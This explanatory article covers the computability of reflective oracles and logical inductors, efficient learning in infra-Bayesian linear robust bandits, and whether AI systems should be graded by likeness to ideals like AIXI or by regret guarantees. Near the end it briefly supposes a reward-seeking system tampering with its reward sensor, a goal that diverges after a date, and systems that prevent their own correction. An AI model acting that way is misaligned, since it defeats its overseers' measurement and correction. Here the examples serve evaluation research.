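An algorithm can find a reflective oracle by elimination. If a proposed set of answers is not reflective, a finite calculation will reveal the error. For example, it may show that a program outputs 1 with probability above 0.7, although the proposed oracle doesn't always answer yes when asked whether it does.

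The algorithm considers longer and longer lists of questions and rounds the answers' probabilities more and more finely. It discards lists where it has found an error and uses the first one that remains. Since a reflective oracle exists, its answers converge if it tries the lists in a suitable order. But there is no computable limit on how long an error may take to appear.

Wyeth and Hutter conclude that reflective AIXI has an anytime algorithm, which makes some of its choices at random. They see this as another advantage over AIXI, besides the reflective agent's ability to represent itself. However, the algorithm can't have a computable rate of convergence, because that would make the oracle computable.

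### Why logical inductors are slow

A logical inductor's prices on any given day are exactly computable. But Garrabrant and colleagues give no bound on their algorithm's running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and possible prices. Several steps make it slow:

- The algorithm searches through lists of prices. With 1,000 possible prices for each of 50 sentences, there are $10^{150}$ lists.
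- For each list, it checks every combination of truth values. Fifty sentences have about $10^{15}$ combinations.
- It adds another trader every day, and traders can have any polynomial time limit. If one of the first 100 traders has a limit of $n^{10}$ steps, running it on day 100 could take $10^{20}$ steps, or about 3,000 years at a billion steps a second.
- To enforce the traders' budgets, it must calculate what each trader could have lost in every plausible world on every earlier day.

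A better algorithm could avoid some of this work, but no logical inductor can be efficient. Let $\chi_n$ again be the sentence "on day $n$ the price of $\chi_n$ is below 0.6". Its price on day $n$ converges to 0.6, so the price of its negation converges to 0.4. If a program could compute the prices efficiently, it could also efficiently write down, for each $n$, whichever of $\chi_n$ and its negation was true. These sentences would form an efficiently generated sequence of theorems, so their prices would have to converge to 1, which contradicts the limits of 0.6 and 0.4.

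### Why no computable rate of convergence exists

Faster computers would shorten the calculation for each day but wouldn't reduce the number of days before the prices become accurate. No algorithm can calculate that number for every sentence. This can be proved by contradiction for an inductor that reasons about Peano arithmetic, assuming that the axioms are consistent:

1. Suppose an algorithm calculates, for every sentence $\phi$, a day $N(\phi)$ from which the price of $\phi$ stays within 1/4 of its limit.
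2. A provable sentence has a limiting price of 1, so its price on day $N(\phi)$ is at least 3/4. A refutable sentence has a limiting price of 0, so its price on that day is at most 1/4.
3. We could therefore write a program $S$ that computes this price and answers "yes" if it is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. $S$ would always finish, and it would answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one. It could give either answer to the remaining sentences.
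4. Now let $\sigma$ be the sentence "$S$ answers no to $\sigma$". If $S$ answers "no", running $S$ provides a proof of $\sigma$, so $S$ should have answered "yes". If $S$ answers "yes", running $S$ provides a refutation of $\sigma$, so $S$ should have answered "no".

Both answers lead to a contradiction, so the algorithm in step 1 can't exist. Garrabrant and colleagues also ruled out a computable deadline for theorems alone, so no computable function of a theorem's length limits how long its price can take to approach 1.

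There is also a trade-off between the time an inductor spends computing each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to converge. Garrabrant and colleagues leave its size as an open problem.

### Linear robust bandits

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for linear robust bandits, a type of infra-Bayesian problem. The learner must choose each arm in polynomial time, and its regret over $T$ rounds must grow no faster than some fixed power of $T$ smaller than 1.

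If average regret only had to tend to zero, a learner that needed $2^{100}$ steps for a calculation could act foolishly for the first $2^{100}$ rounds and still meet the requirement. By then, the calculation would be short relative to the number of rounds.

In a linear robust bandit, each arm is a point $x$ in one ball and each outcome is a point $y$ in another. The reward is a linear function of both, $r(x,y)=a\cdot x+b\cdot y$. A hypothesis consists of linear equations for the average outcome:

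$$Cy+Bx+d=0.$$

In every round the learner picks an arm, and an opponent can then pick any distribution of outcomes whose average satisfies the true equations. The learner knows the two balls and the reward function but not $B$, $C$ or $d$. The equations must meet a technical condition that rules out cases where the set of solutions barely touches the ball of outcomes.

For example, suppose a machine has a dial $x$ that goes from −1 to 1, and two measurements, $y_1$ and $y_2$, which form a point in a disc of radius 1. The true equation is $y_1+y_2=0.5x$, so the dial determines the average total but not how it divides between the two measurements. The reward is $2y_1+y_2$. With the dial at 0, the opponent can lower the average reward to −0.71. With the dial at 1, the opponent can lower it only to about 0.09, which is the best guarantee available. The learner's regret is how far its reward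 falls short of 0.09 a round.

### Learning the equations with an ellipsoid

Linear equations let the learner apply what it learns about one arm to others. Suppose the average measurements are (0.3, −0.3) with the dial at 0 and (0.4, 0.1) with the dial at 1. Their midpoint, (0.35, −0.1), must then be a possible average with the dial at 0.5.

To use this property, the learner combines the arm and the outcome into one vector, $w=(1,x,y)$. The vectors that satisfy the equations form a linear subspace. If there were no noise, the learner could record every new direction it observed in this subspace. Since its averages are noisy, it instead uses an ellipsoid,

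$$E=\{w : w^{\mathsf T}V^{-1}w\le1\},$$

which starts as a small ball and grows in the directions the learner observes. The matrix $V$ determines its shape.

Kosoy and Pathak's simpler learner plays in blocks of $n$ rounds:

1. For each arm, it treats an outcome $y$ as possible if $(1,x,y)$ is in the ellipsoid.
2. If an arm has no possible outcomes, the learner plays it to find out more. Otherwise, it plays the arm whose worst possible outcome gives the highest reward.
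3. After $n$ rounds with the same arm, it calculates the average outcome $\bar y$.
4. If $\bar w=(1,x,\bar y)$ is outside the ellipsoid, it replaces $V$ with $V+\bar w\bar w^{\mathsf T}$, which expands the ellipsoid to include the new point.

The choice of arm is optimistic because the learner hasn't yet seen everything the opponent can do. Apart from an error of about $1/\sqrt n$ due to noise, the ellipsoid contains only outcomes that the true equations allow. An arm's worst outcome in the ellipsoid is therefore at least about as good as its true worst outcome, so the chosen arm's worst outcome in the ellipsoid is at least about as good as the best true guarantee of any arm.

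If the average outcome is in the ellipsoid, the arm keeps this promise, and regret in that block is at most about $\sqrt n$. If it is outside, regret may be as high as about $n$, but expanding the ellipsoid more than doubles the determinant of $V$. This can happen only about $\log n$ times, so total regret is at most roughly

$$n\log n+\frac{T}{\sqrt n}.$$

Choosing $n\approx T^{2/3}$ makes both terms about $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. The learner doesn't have to discover every equation or every move available to the opponent, because a move the opponent never makes can't lower the learner's reward.

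### Reaching the square-root rate

Blocks of fixed length waste rounds, because an arm may disappoint long before its block ends. The better learner, which OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra found from the researchers' notes, can end a block after any round. It gives each arm the score

$$U(x)=\min_y\bigl[r(x,y)+\lambda\,p(x,y)\bigr],\qquad p(x,y)=w^{\mathsf T}V^{-1}w.$$

The number $p$ is large for outcomes unlike those seen before. Adding $\lambda p$ makes these outcomes look less harmful, so the learner stays optimistic without ruling them out completely.

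The learner plays the arm with the highest score, updates the average outcome after every round, and ends the block once $n\,p(x,\bar y)\ge1$, where $n$ is now the number of rounds so far in the block. A block lasts about two rounds if $p$ stays near 0.5 and about 1,000 if it stays near 0.001. When the block ends, the learner adds $n\,\bar w\bar w^{\mathsf T}$ to $V$, which gives more weight to averages from longer blocks.

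For some $c$ that grows only slowly with $T$, an outcome's reward falls short of the arm's true guarantee by at most $c\sqrt p$. This is never more than $\lambda p+c^2/(4\lambda)$, so regret in a block of $n$ rounds is at most

$$\lambda\,n\,p(x,\bar y)+\frac{c^2n}{4\lambda}.$$

The stopping rule keeps $np$ below a constant, so the first term is at most a constant times $\lambda$ per block. There are about $\log T$ blocks, and the second terms add up to $c^2T/(4\lambda)$. Setting $\lambda\approx\sqrt T$ gives total regret of about $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

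The constants are still very large. In the dial example, the explicit bound remains above the greatest possible regret even after a trillion rounds, although the learner may do much better in practice.

Choosing an arm is also a difficult calculation, because the learner must maximise a score that is itself a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite this minimum as a maximum, which turns the task into maximising a quadratic function under six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. A 2016 theorem by Daniel Bienstock gives a polynomial-time algorithm for problems with a fixed number of such constraints.

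### Where efficient learning becomes hard

This method depends on the balls' smooth shape, since a single quadratic constraint describes a ball in any number of dimensions. Kosoy and Pathak show that several small changes make the problem NP-hard. An efficient learner would then give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP, including many that researchers have long failed to solve efficiently.

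In three of these cases, finding the best arm is hard even if the learner knows the true equations. A learner with low regret could solve this planning problem. We could simulate the learner against an opponent that always chooses the worst allowed outcomes, then take the arm it chose in a random round. If the simulation was long enough, that arm would probably be nearly the best.

The first case replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of lists of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1, such as market shares. Kosoy and Pathak use such a bandit to encode the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. If the best division has $M$ links between the groups (2 for a triangle), the best guaranteed reward is $2\gamma\sqrt M$, where $\gamma$ is a known scale. An efficient learner would therefore find $M$ for any network, which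 is an NP-hard problem.

In the second case, the outcomes still form a ball, but the arms can form any polytope, a shape with flat faces. A 50-dimensional cube has only 100 faces but about $10^{15}$ corners. Each corner can represent a way to split a 50-point network into two groups, and the guaranteed reward is higher when more links run between the groups.

This difficulty does not arise when the arms form a simplex. A simplex has only one more corner than dimensions, and no arm inside it is better than choosing among the corners at random, so a standard bandit algorithm can learn efficiently.

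The third case keeps both balls but uses trilinear constraints, in which the coefficients of the outcome can depend on the arm. For some of these bandits, computing the best guaranteed reward also gives the size of the largest clique in a network, the largest group whose members are all linked to one another. In the bandit that proves this, each arm has only one possible average outcome, so the opponent can't influence the average reward and the difficulty comes entirely from finding the best arm. Kosoy had already proved a square-root regret bound for a larger class that includes this case, so a small bound on regret doesn't guarantee that an efficient learner exists.

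In a fourth example, planning is easy but learning is hard. The true hypothesis is a hidden group $U$ of $k$ people, and each arm is a group $A$ of the same size. The guaranteed reward is the share of pairs in $A$ that are also in $U$. An agent that knows $U$ can get the full reward by choosing $A=U$.

But suppose the opponent shows the learner the same network of friendships every round and rewards it with the share of pairs in $A$ who are friends. If the network contains a group of $k$ mutual friends, that group could be $U$, so a learner with low regret must eventually find such a group. For $k=5$, a group with one missing friendship has 9 pairs of friends out of 10, so choosing it gives the learner 0.1 less per round than choosing a group of mutual friends. An efficient learner would therefore solve the clique problem, even though planning is easy once $U$ is known.

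Kosoy and Pathak leave open which other problems have efficient learners. Appel and Kosoy give regret bounds for their general method for robust decisions, which includes a form of reinforcement learning, but they give no result on whether the method can be computed efficiently.

### Algorithms for infra-Bayesian physicalism

There appears to be no published algorithm for a complete infra-Bayesian physicalist agent. The bridge transform, which determines which programs a hypothetical world is running, is defined using every function that maps tables of program outputs to tables of program outputs. The obvious approach is to check each function separately, which is too slow even in very small cases. Three programs with one-bit outputs have 8 possible tables and $8^8$, or about 17 million, such functions. Five programs have 32 tables and about $10^{48}$ functions. A cleverer method might avoid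 these separate checks, but the full theory also has to cover all the programs the agent might care about.

Kosoy and Appel suggest a program that reads its own code, but it would have to search through every policy. The theory has no general regret bound, so even if the program worked, no one would know how quickly it would learn to act well.

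## Should a system be graded by likeness to an ideal or by a guarantee?

A system can be graded by how closely its beliefs or actions match those of an ideal agent, or by its performance, meaning how much reward it loses or how much money others could make by betting against it. An evaluator who can measure performance should grade by that, because a system can copy an ideal agent almost perfectly and still do worse than one that does nothing. But a record of past performance covers only some situations, and researchers disagree about what should guide an evaluator in the rest.

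### Why a close copy can do badly

Suppose an ideal agent crosses a bridge in ten exact steps and receives a reward of 1. Any wrong step leads to a fall, which gives a reward of −10, and staying put gives 0. A copy that gets each step right 95% of the time crosses safely with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, so its expected reward is about 0.6 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4.

| System | Steps that match the ideal agent's | Expected reward |
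|---|---|---|
| Ideal agent | 100% | 1 |
| Copy with 0.1% errors | 99.9% | 0.89 |
| Copy with 1% errors | 99% | −0.05 |
| Copy with 5% errors | 95% | −3.41 |
| Stays put | 0% | 0 |
| Takes a ferry that costs 0.1 | 0% | 0.9 |

*An Incomplete Theory for RL* lists error amplification as one of three fundamental challenges for reinforcement learning in large worlds. If an agent crossing a bridge goes wrong with probability $\delta$ at each step, its chance of falling within $H$ steps is at most $H\delta$, so copying an ideal closely ensures good performance only when $\delta$ is much smaller than $1/H$. On a bridge of a thousand steps, keeping the expected loss below 0.1 would require an error rate of about one in 110,000.

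If the copy could retry a wrong step, it would need about 10.5 steps on average instead of 10, and 95% likeness would be excellent. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) separates these two situations. Good average performance is enough when no single action is catastrophic, but otherwise avoiding the worst failures is important.

Comparing beliefs has the same problem. Suppose the agent can walk perfectly but doesn't know whether the bridge will hold. Crossing is worthwhile if the probability that it holds is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the ideal agent's probability is 85% and the system's is 95%, the ten-point gap makes the system cross when it should stay. If the probabilities are 20% and 60%, both stay, so the forty-point gap does no harm.

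An evaluator can fix this by weighting each difference by the reward it loses. Let $V^*(h)$ be the highest total reward that an agent can expect after the history $h$, and $Q^*(h,a)$ the highest it can expect if it now takes action $a$. The expected loss of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$V^*-V^\pi=E_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\bigl(V^*(h_t)-Q^*(h_t,a_t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

On the bridge, a correct step loses nothing, and a wrong one lowers the best possible total from 1 to −10, a loss of 11. The copy with 5% errors falls with probability 0.401, so it loses 4.41 on average. Weighting errors by their loss in this way grades performance, but it requires the ideal agent's values, which nobody can calculate for AIXI. In chess, computers have calculated perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces, so an evaluator can check whether a move in those positions throws away a win and ignore which winning move was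 chosen.

Looking for an ideal agent's parts inside a system can mislead too. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) describe AIQI, an agent that predicts the future reward from each action without using a model of its environment, unlike AIXI. They prove that if AIQI has a grain of truth, it eventually comes within a chosen margin of the best possible value. An evaluator who required an AIXI-like world model would wrongly fail it. But the theorem covers only the long run, so it wouldn't help an evaluator with a finite record either.

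### What a finite record can show

Suppose an evaluator has a record of 300 crossings by one trained system, with no falls. If the system fell 1% of the time, it would have only a 5% chance of producing such a record. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident, without using any theory of ideal agents, that crossing earns at least 0.89 on average. If each fall lost 1,000, however, a 1% chance of falling would mean an average loss of about 9. The evaluator would then need about 3,000 crossings without a fall to show that crossing is better than staying put.

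These calculations assume that future crossings resemble the recorded ones. If the bridge was dry throughout the test, the record provides no direct evidence about crossing it when it is icy. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that a model may do well in training but act unsafely in a different setting.

### AIXI as a prediction about trained systems

If capable agents converge towards AIXI, as Wyeth and Ebtekar of AIXI Labs believe, an evaluator could use AIXI to predict what a system will do in new situations. Wyeth also provisionally holds that AIXI is the minimal model that captures the problem of aligning a superintelligence. Textbook theories of reinforcement learning usually assume that an agent can recover from its mistakes, so they leave out traps, such as when developers build a system that prevents them from correcting it.

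Wyeth and Ebtekar would study efficient algorithms with proofs if any were known for such general worlds. But they think requiring worst-case efficiency is too restrictive, because artificial intelligence has long used learned shortcuts on problems that are intractable in general. This is a fair point about the limits of NP-hardness results. They count against there being an efficient learner that handles every robust bandit in a class, but a trained system may still do well on the bandits it encounters.

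In the discussion of its founding announcement, the group described large language models as the best known approximation to AIXI, but said it would not advocate training them to be more like AIXI and might advocate the opposite. An evaluator who agrees would treat a high score for likeness to AIXI as a warning, because AIXI pursues only reward.

The critic who thinks AIXI solves the wrong problem accepts that theorists can define a series of agents that converges to AIXI, but sees little reason to think that systems trained by popular methods will converge to it. Developers mostly use pretraining followed by reinforcement learning on separate episodes, with a fairly secure reward channel. The critic expects them to extend this method only in ways that still get systems to do what developers want.

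Wyeth had already argued in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* (2026) that systems trained on very short tasks may rely on rules of thumb, but that longer training on varied tasks strongly favours exploring and planning for reward. Both sides could therefore be right about different stages of development. Neither has a theorem that an evaluator could use to determine which stage a particular system has reached.

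The disagreement suggests a test. Suppose the bridge system gets its reward when a sensor on the far bank detects a weight. A system that pursues reward might throw a stone onto the sensor if that were easier than crossing, while a system that had learned to value crossing would still walk. The two could behave identically in all 300 recorded crossings, so the evaluator would need to test them at a bridge with loose stones nearby. A commenter on *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026), another article by Wyeth, proposed using AIXI as a baseline in roughly this way, to study when and how closely trained agents resemble it.

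Such a test can support or weaken a prediction, but it doesn't measure the system's distance from AIXI. Wyeth concedes in the same discussion that statements about AIXI will hold for real systems only asymptotically, at best. A system might also pursue a substitute for reward that matches it only until, for example, the year changes to 2027, and no record from 2026 would reveal the difference. Wyeth now takes this possibility less seriously, because a change that disrupted a system's goals might also disrupt its abilities. That would make the failure less dangerous, but nobody has shown that goals and abilities must fail together.

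### Guarantees and efficient algorithms

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy also starts from AIXI but asks for provable guarantees and efficient algorithms. AIXI does well on average across possible worlds, but that doesn't ensure it does well in ours, which may not even be among its hypotheses. Kosoy therefore wants performance bounds that hold separately for every environment in a class. One hint of such a guarantee, for Kosoy, is that humans can now design rockets, though evolution selected their ancestors for tasks such as gathering berries and escaping lions.

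On Kosoy's account, an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. An evaluator can therefore test whether the bridge system has learned that ice is slippery without finding a belief about ice inside it. The evaluator can put the system on an icy bridge and measure how much reward it loses compared with an agent that knows ice is slippery.

A guarantee can also allow for hypotheses that are slightly wrong. One form that Kosoy discusses limits regret over $T$ rounds to

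$$\text{a term that grows more slowly than }T\;+\;c\,d\,T,$$

where $d$ is the distance from the true environment to the nearest hypothesis and $c$ is a constant. If $cd=0.01$, the average loss per round eventually falls to about 0.01 or less. Researchers have proved a bound of this kind for one type of reinforcement learning, though it measures the error in predicted values instead of in models of the environment.

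If a guarantee like this applied to the bridge system and covered icy bridges, the evaluator would learn more from it than from any number of dry crossings. But a guarantee is a theorem about a particular algorithm, and a typical trained neural network doesn't come with such a theorem. In the comments on *We are confused about agency* (2026), Wyeth points out that designing something that works predictably is often easier than verifying something already built. For example, programmers can write programs that they can verify, even though they can't verify arbitrary programs.

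An evaluator can still use another algorithm's regret bound as a benchmark for the recorded crossings. But passing shows only that the system did well on those crossings. The theorem is about the other algorithm, so it doesn't guarantee how this system will behave on ice.

The available guarantees are also narrow. Kosoy acknowledges that the known priors with efficient learning algorithms are too limited for sophisticated models of the real world and assume that no mistake is irreversible. The guarantees therefore don't cover a robot crossing a bridge if a fall would destroy it.

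Kosoy has also proposed a measure of how goal-directed a system is that doesn't require choosing the system's goal in advance. Computing it involves searching for a goal and a prior that make the system's behaviour look successful, with a penalty for contrived explanations. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out that a short program that searches plans by brute force might score low even if it pursued its goal extremely well, because the score can't greatly exceed the length of the program's description. Kosoy agreed that the measure is only a toy model and that a realistic version should take computing time into account.

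### Ideals as definitions of success

Abram Demski has defended using ideals that are too slow to run. Attempts to model how people judge unproved mathematical statements led to logical induction, which is clearly not how people do it. Demski still considers the theory progress because it gives some idea of what it means to judge such statements well. In an exchange with Kosoy, Demski suggested that Kosoy mostly looks for algorithms with low regret, while Demski is still looking for the right kind of regret to measure. Kosoy replied that both tasks matter.

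This use of an ideal supplies a performance criterion that systems with very different mechanisms could meet. It can help an evaluator decide what counts as a mistake before testing begins. For example, if the bridge system gives a 95% probability that the bridge will hold and a 20% probability that it won't, the evaluator can identify the mistake without waiting to see what happens. But the logical induction criterion allows any finite number of such mistakes, so the evaluator must decide separately how many are acceptable.

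### Can an ideal explain why a real system works?

nostalgebraist raises a more general objection in *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?* (2018). Many ideals are rules that search a whole set of practical strategies or average over it. Such a rule can compete with the best strategy in the set, but it is usually too demanding to belong to the set. Solomonoff's predictor, for example, averages over computable predictors but is not computable.

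Any system that someone can build is one of the practical strategies. If it works well because it averages several models, a single program is already doing that averaging. The ideal's only added advantage is that it can average more than any program can. On this view, it is misleading to call a successful system an approximation to the ideal. A strong chess player who consults no one might choose the same moves as someone who consulted every player in the world and gave more weight to the better ones.

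One reply is that an ideal can lead to a practical method, as seems to have happened in chess. Perfect play requires a search to the end of the game, while good programs search a few moves ahead and then estimate who is winning. Nostalgebraist answers that how well a method works when cut short depends on the method itself, and compares this to calculating π. The series $4-\frac43+\frac45-\cdots$ and $3+\frac{4}{2\cdot3\cdot4}-\frac{4}{4\cdot5\cdot6}+\cdots$ both converge to π, but after five terms the first gives about 3.34 and the second about 3.1397. Their common limit doesn't explain why the second is more accurate.

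Another commenter argued that an ideal helps engineers find faults. A program that tracks a camera's movement may simplify the exact problem by assuming that objects keep roughly the same shape. When the program fails, engineers can check that assumption first. This is useful if they derived the system from an ideal and recorded each simplification, but an evaluator who receives a trained neural network usually has no such record.

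Reflective AIXI avoids part of the objection because it is one of the strategies it considers. Nostalgebraist agreed that this result was relevant but replied that it explains why reflective AIXI is well designed without showing whether a real robot is.

If nostalgebraist is right, the evaluator should compare the bridge system with other systems that someone could actually build. This is often practical, but it can't show how much room for improvement remains. If every available robot makes errors on 5% of its steps, even the best one loses an average of 3.4 per crossing. To discover that none of them should cross, the evaluator would have to include "stay put" among the alternatives.
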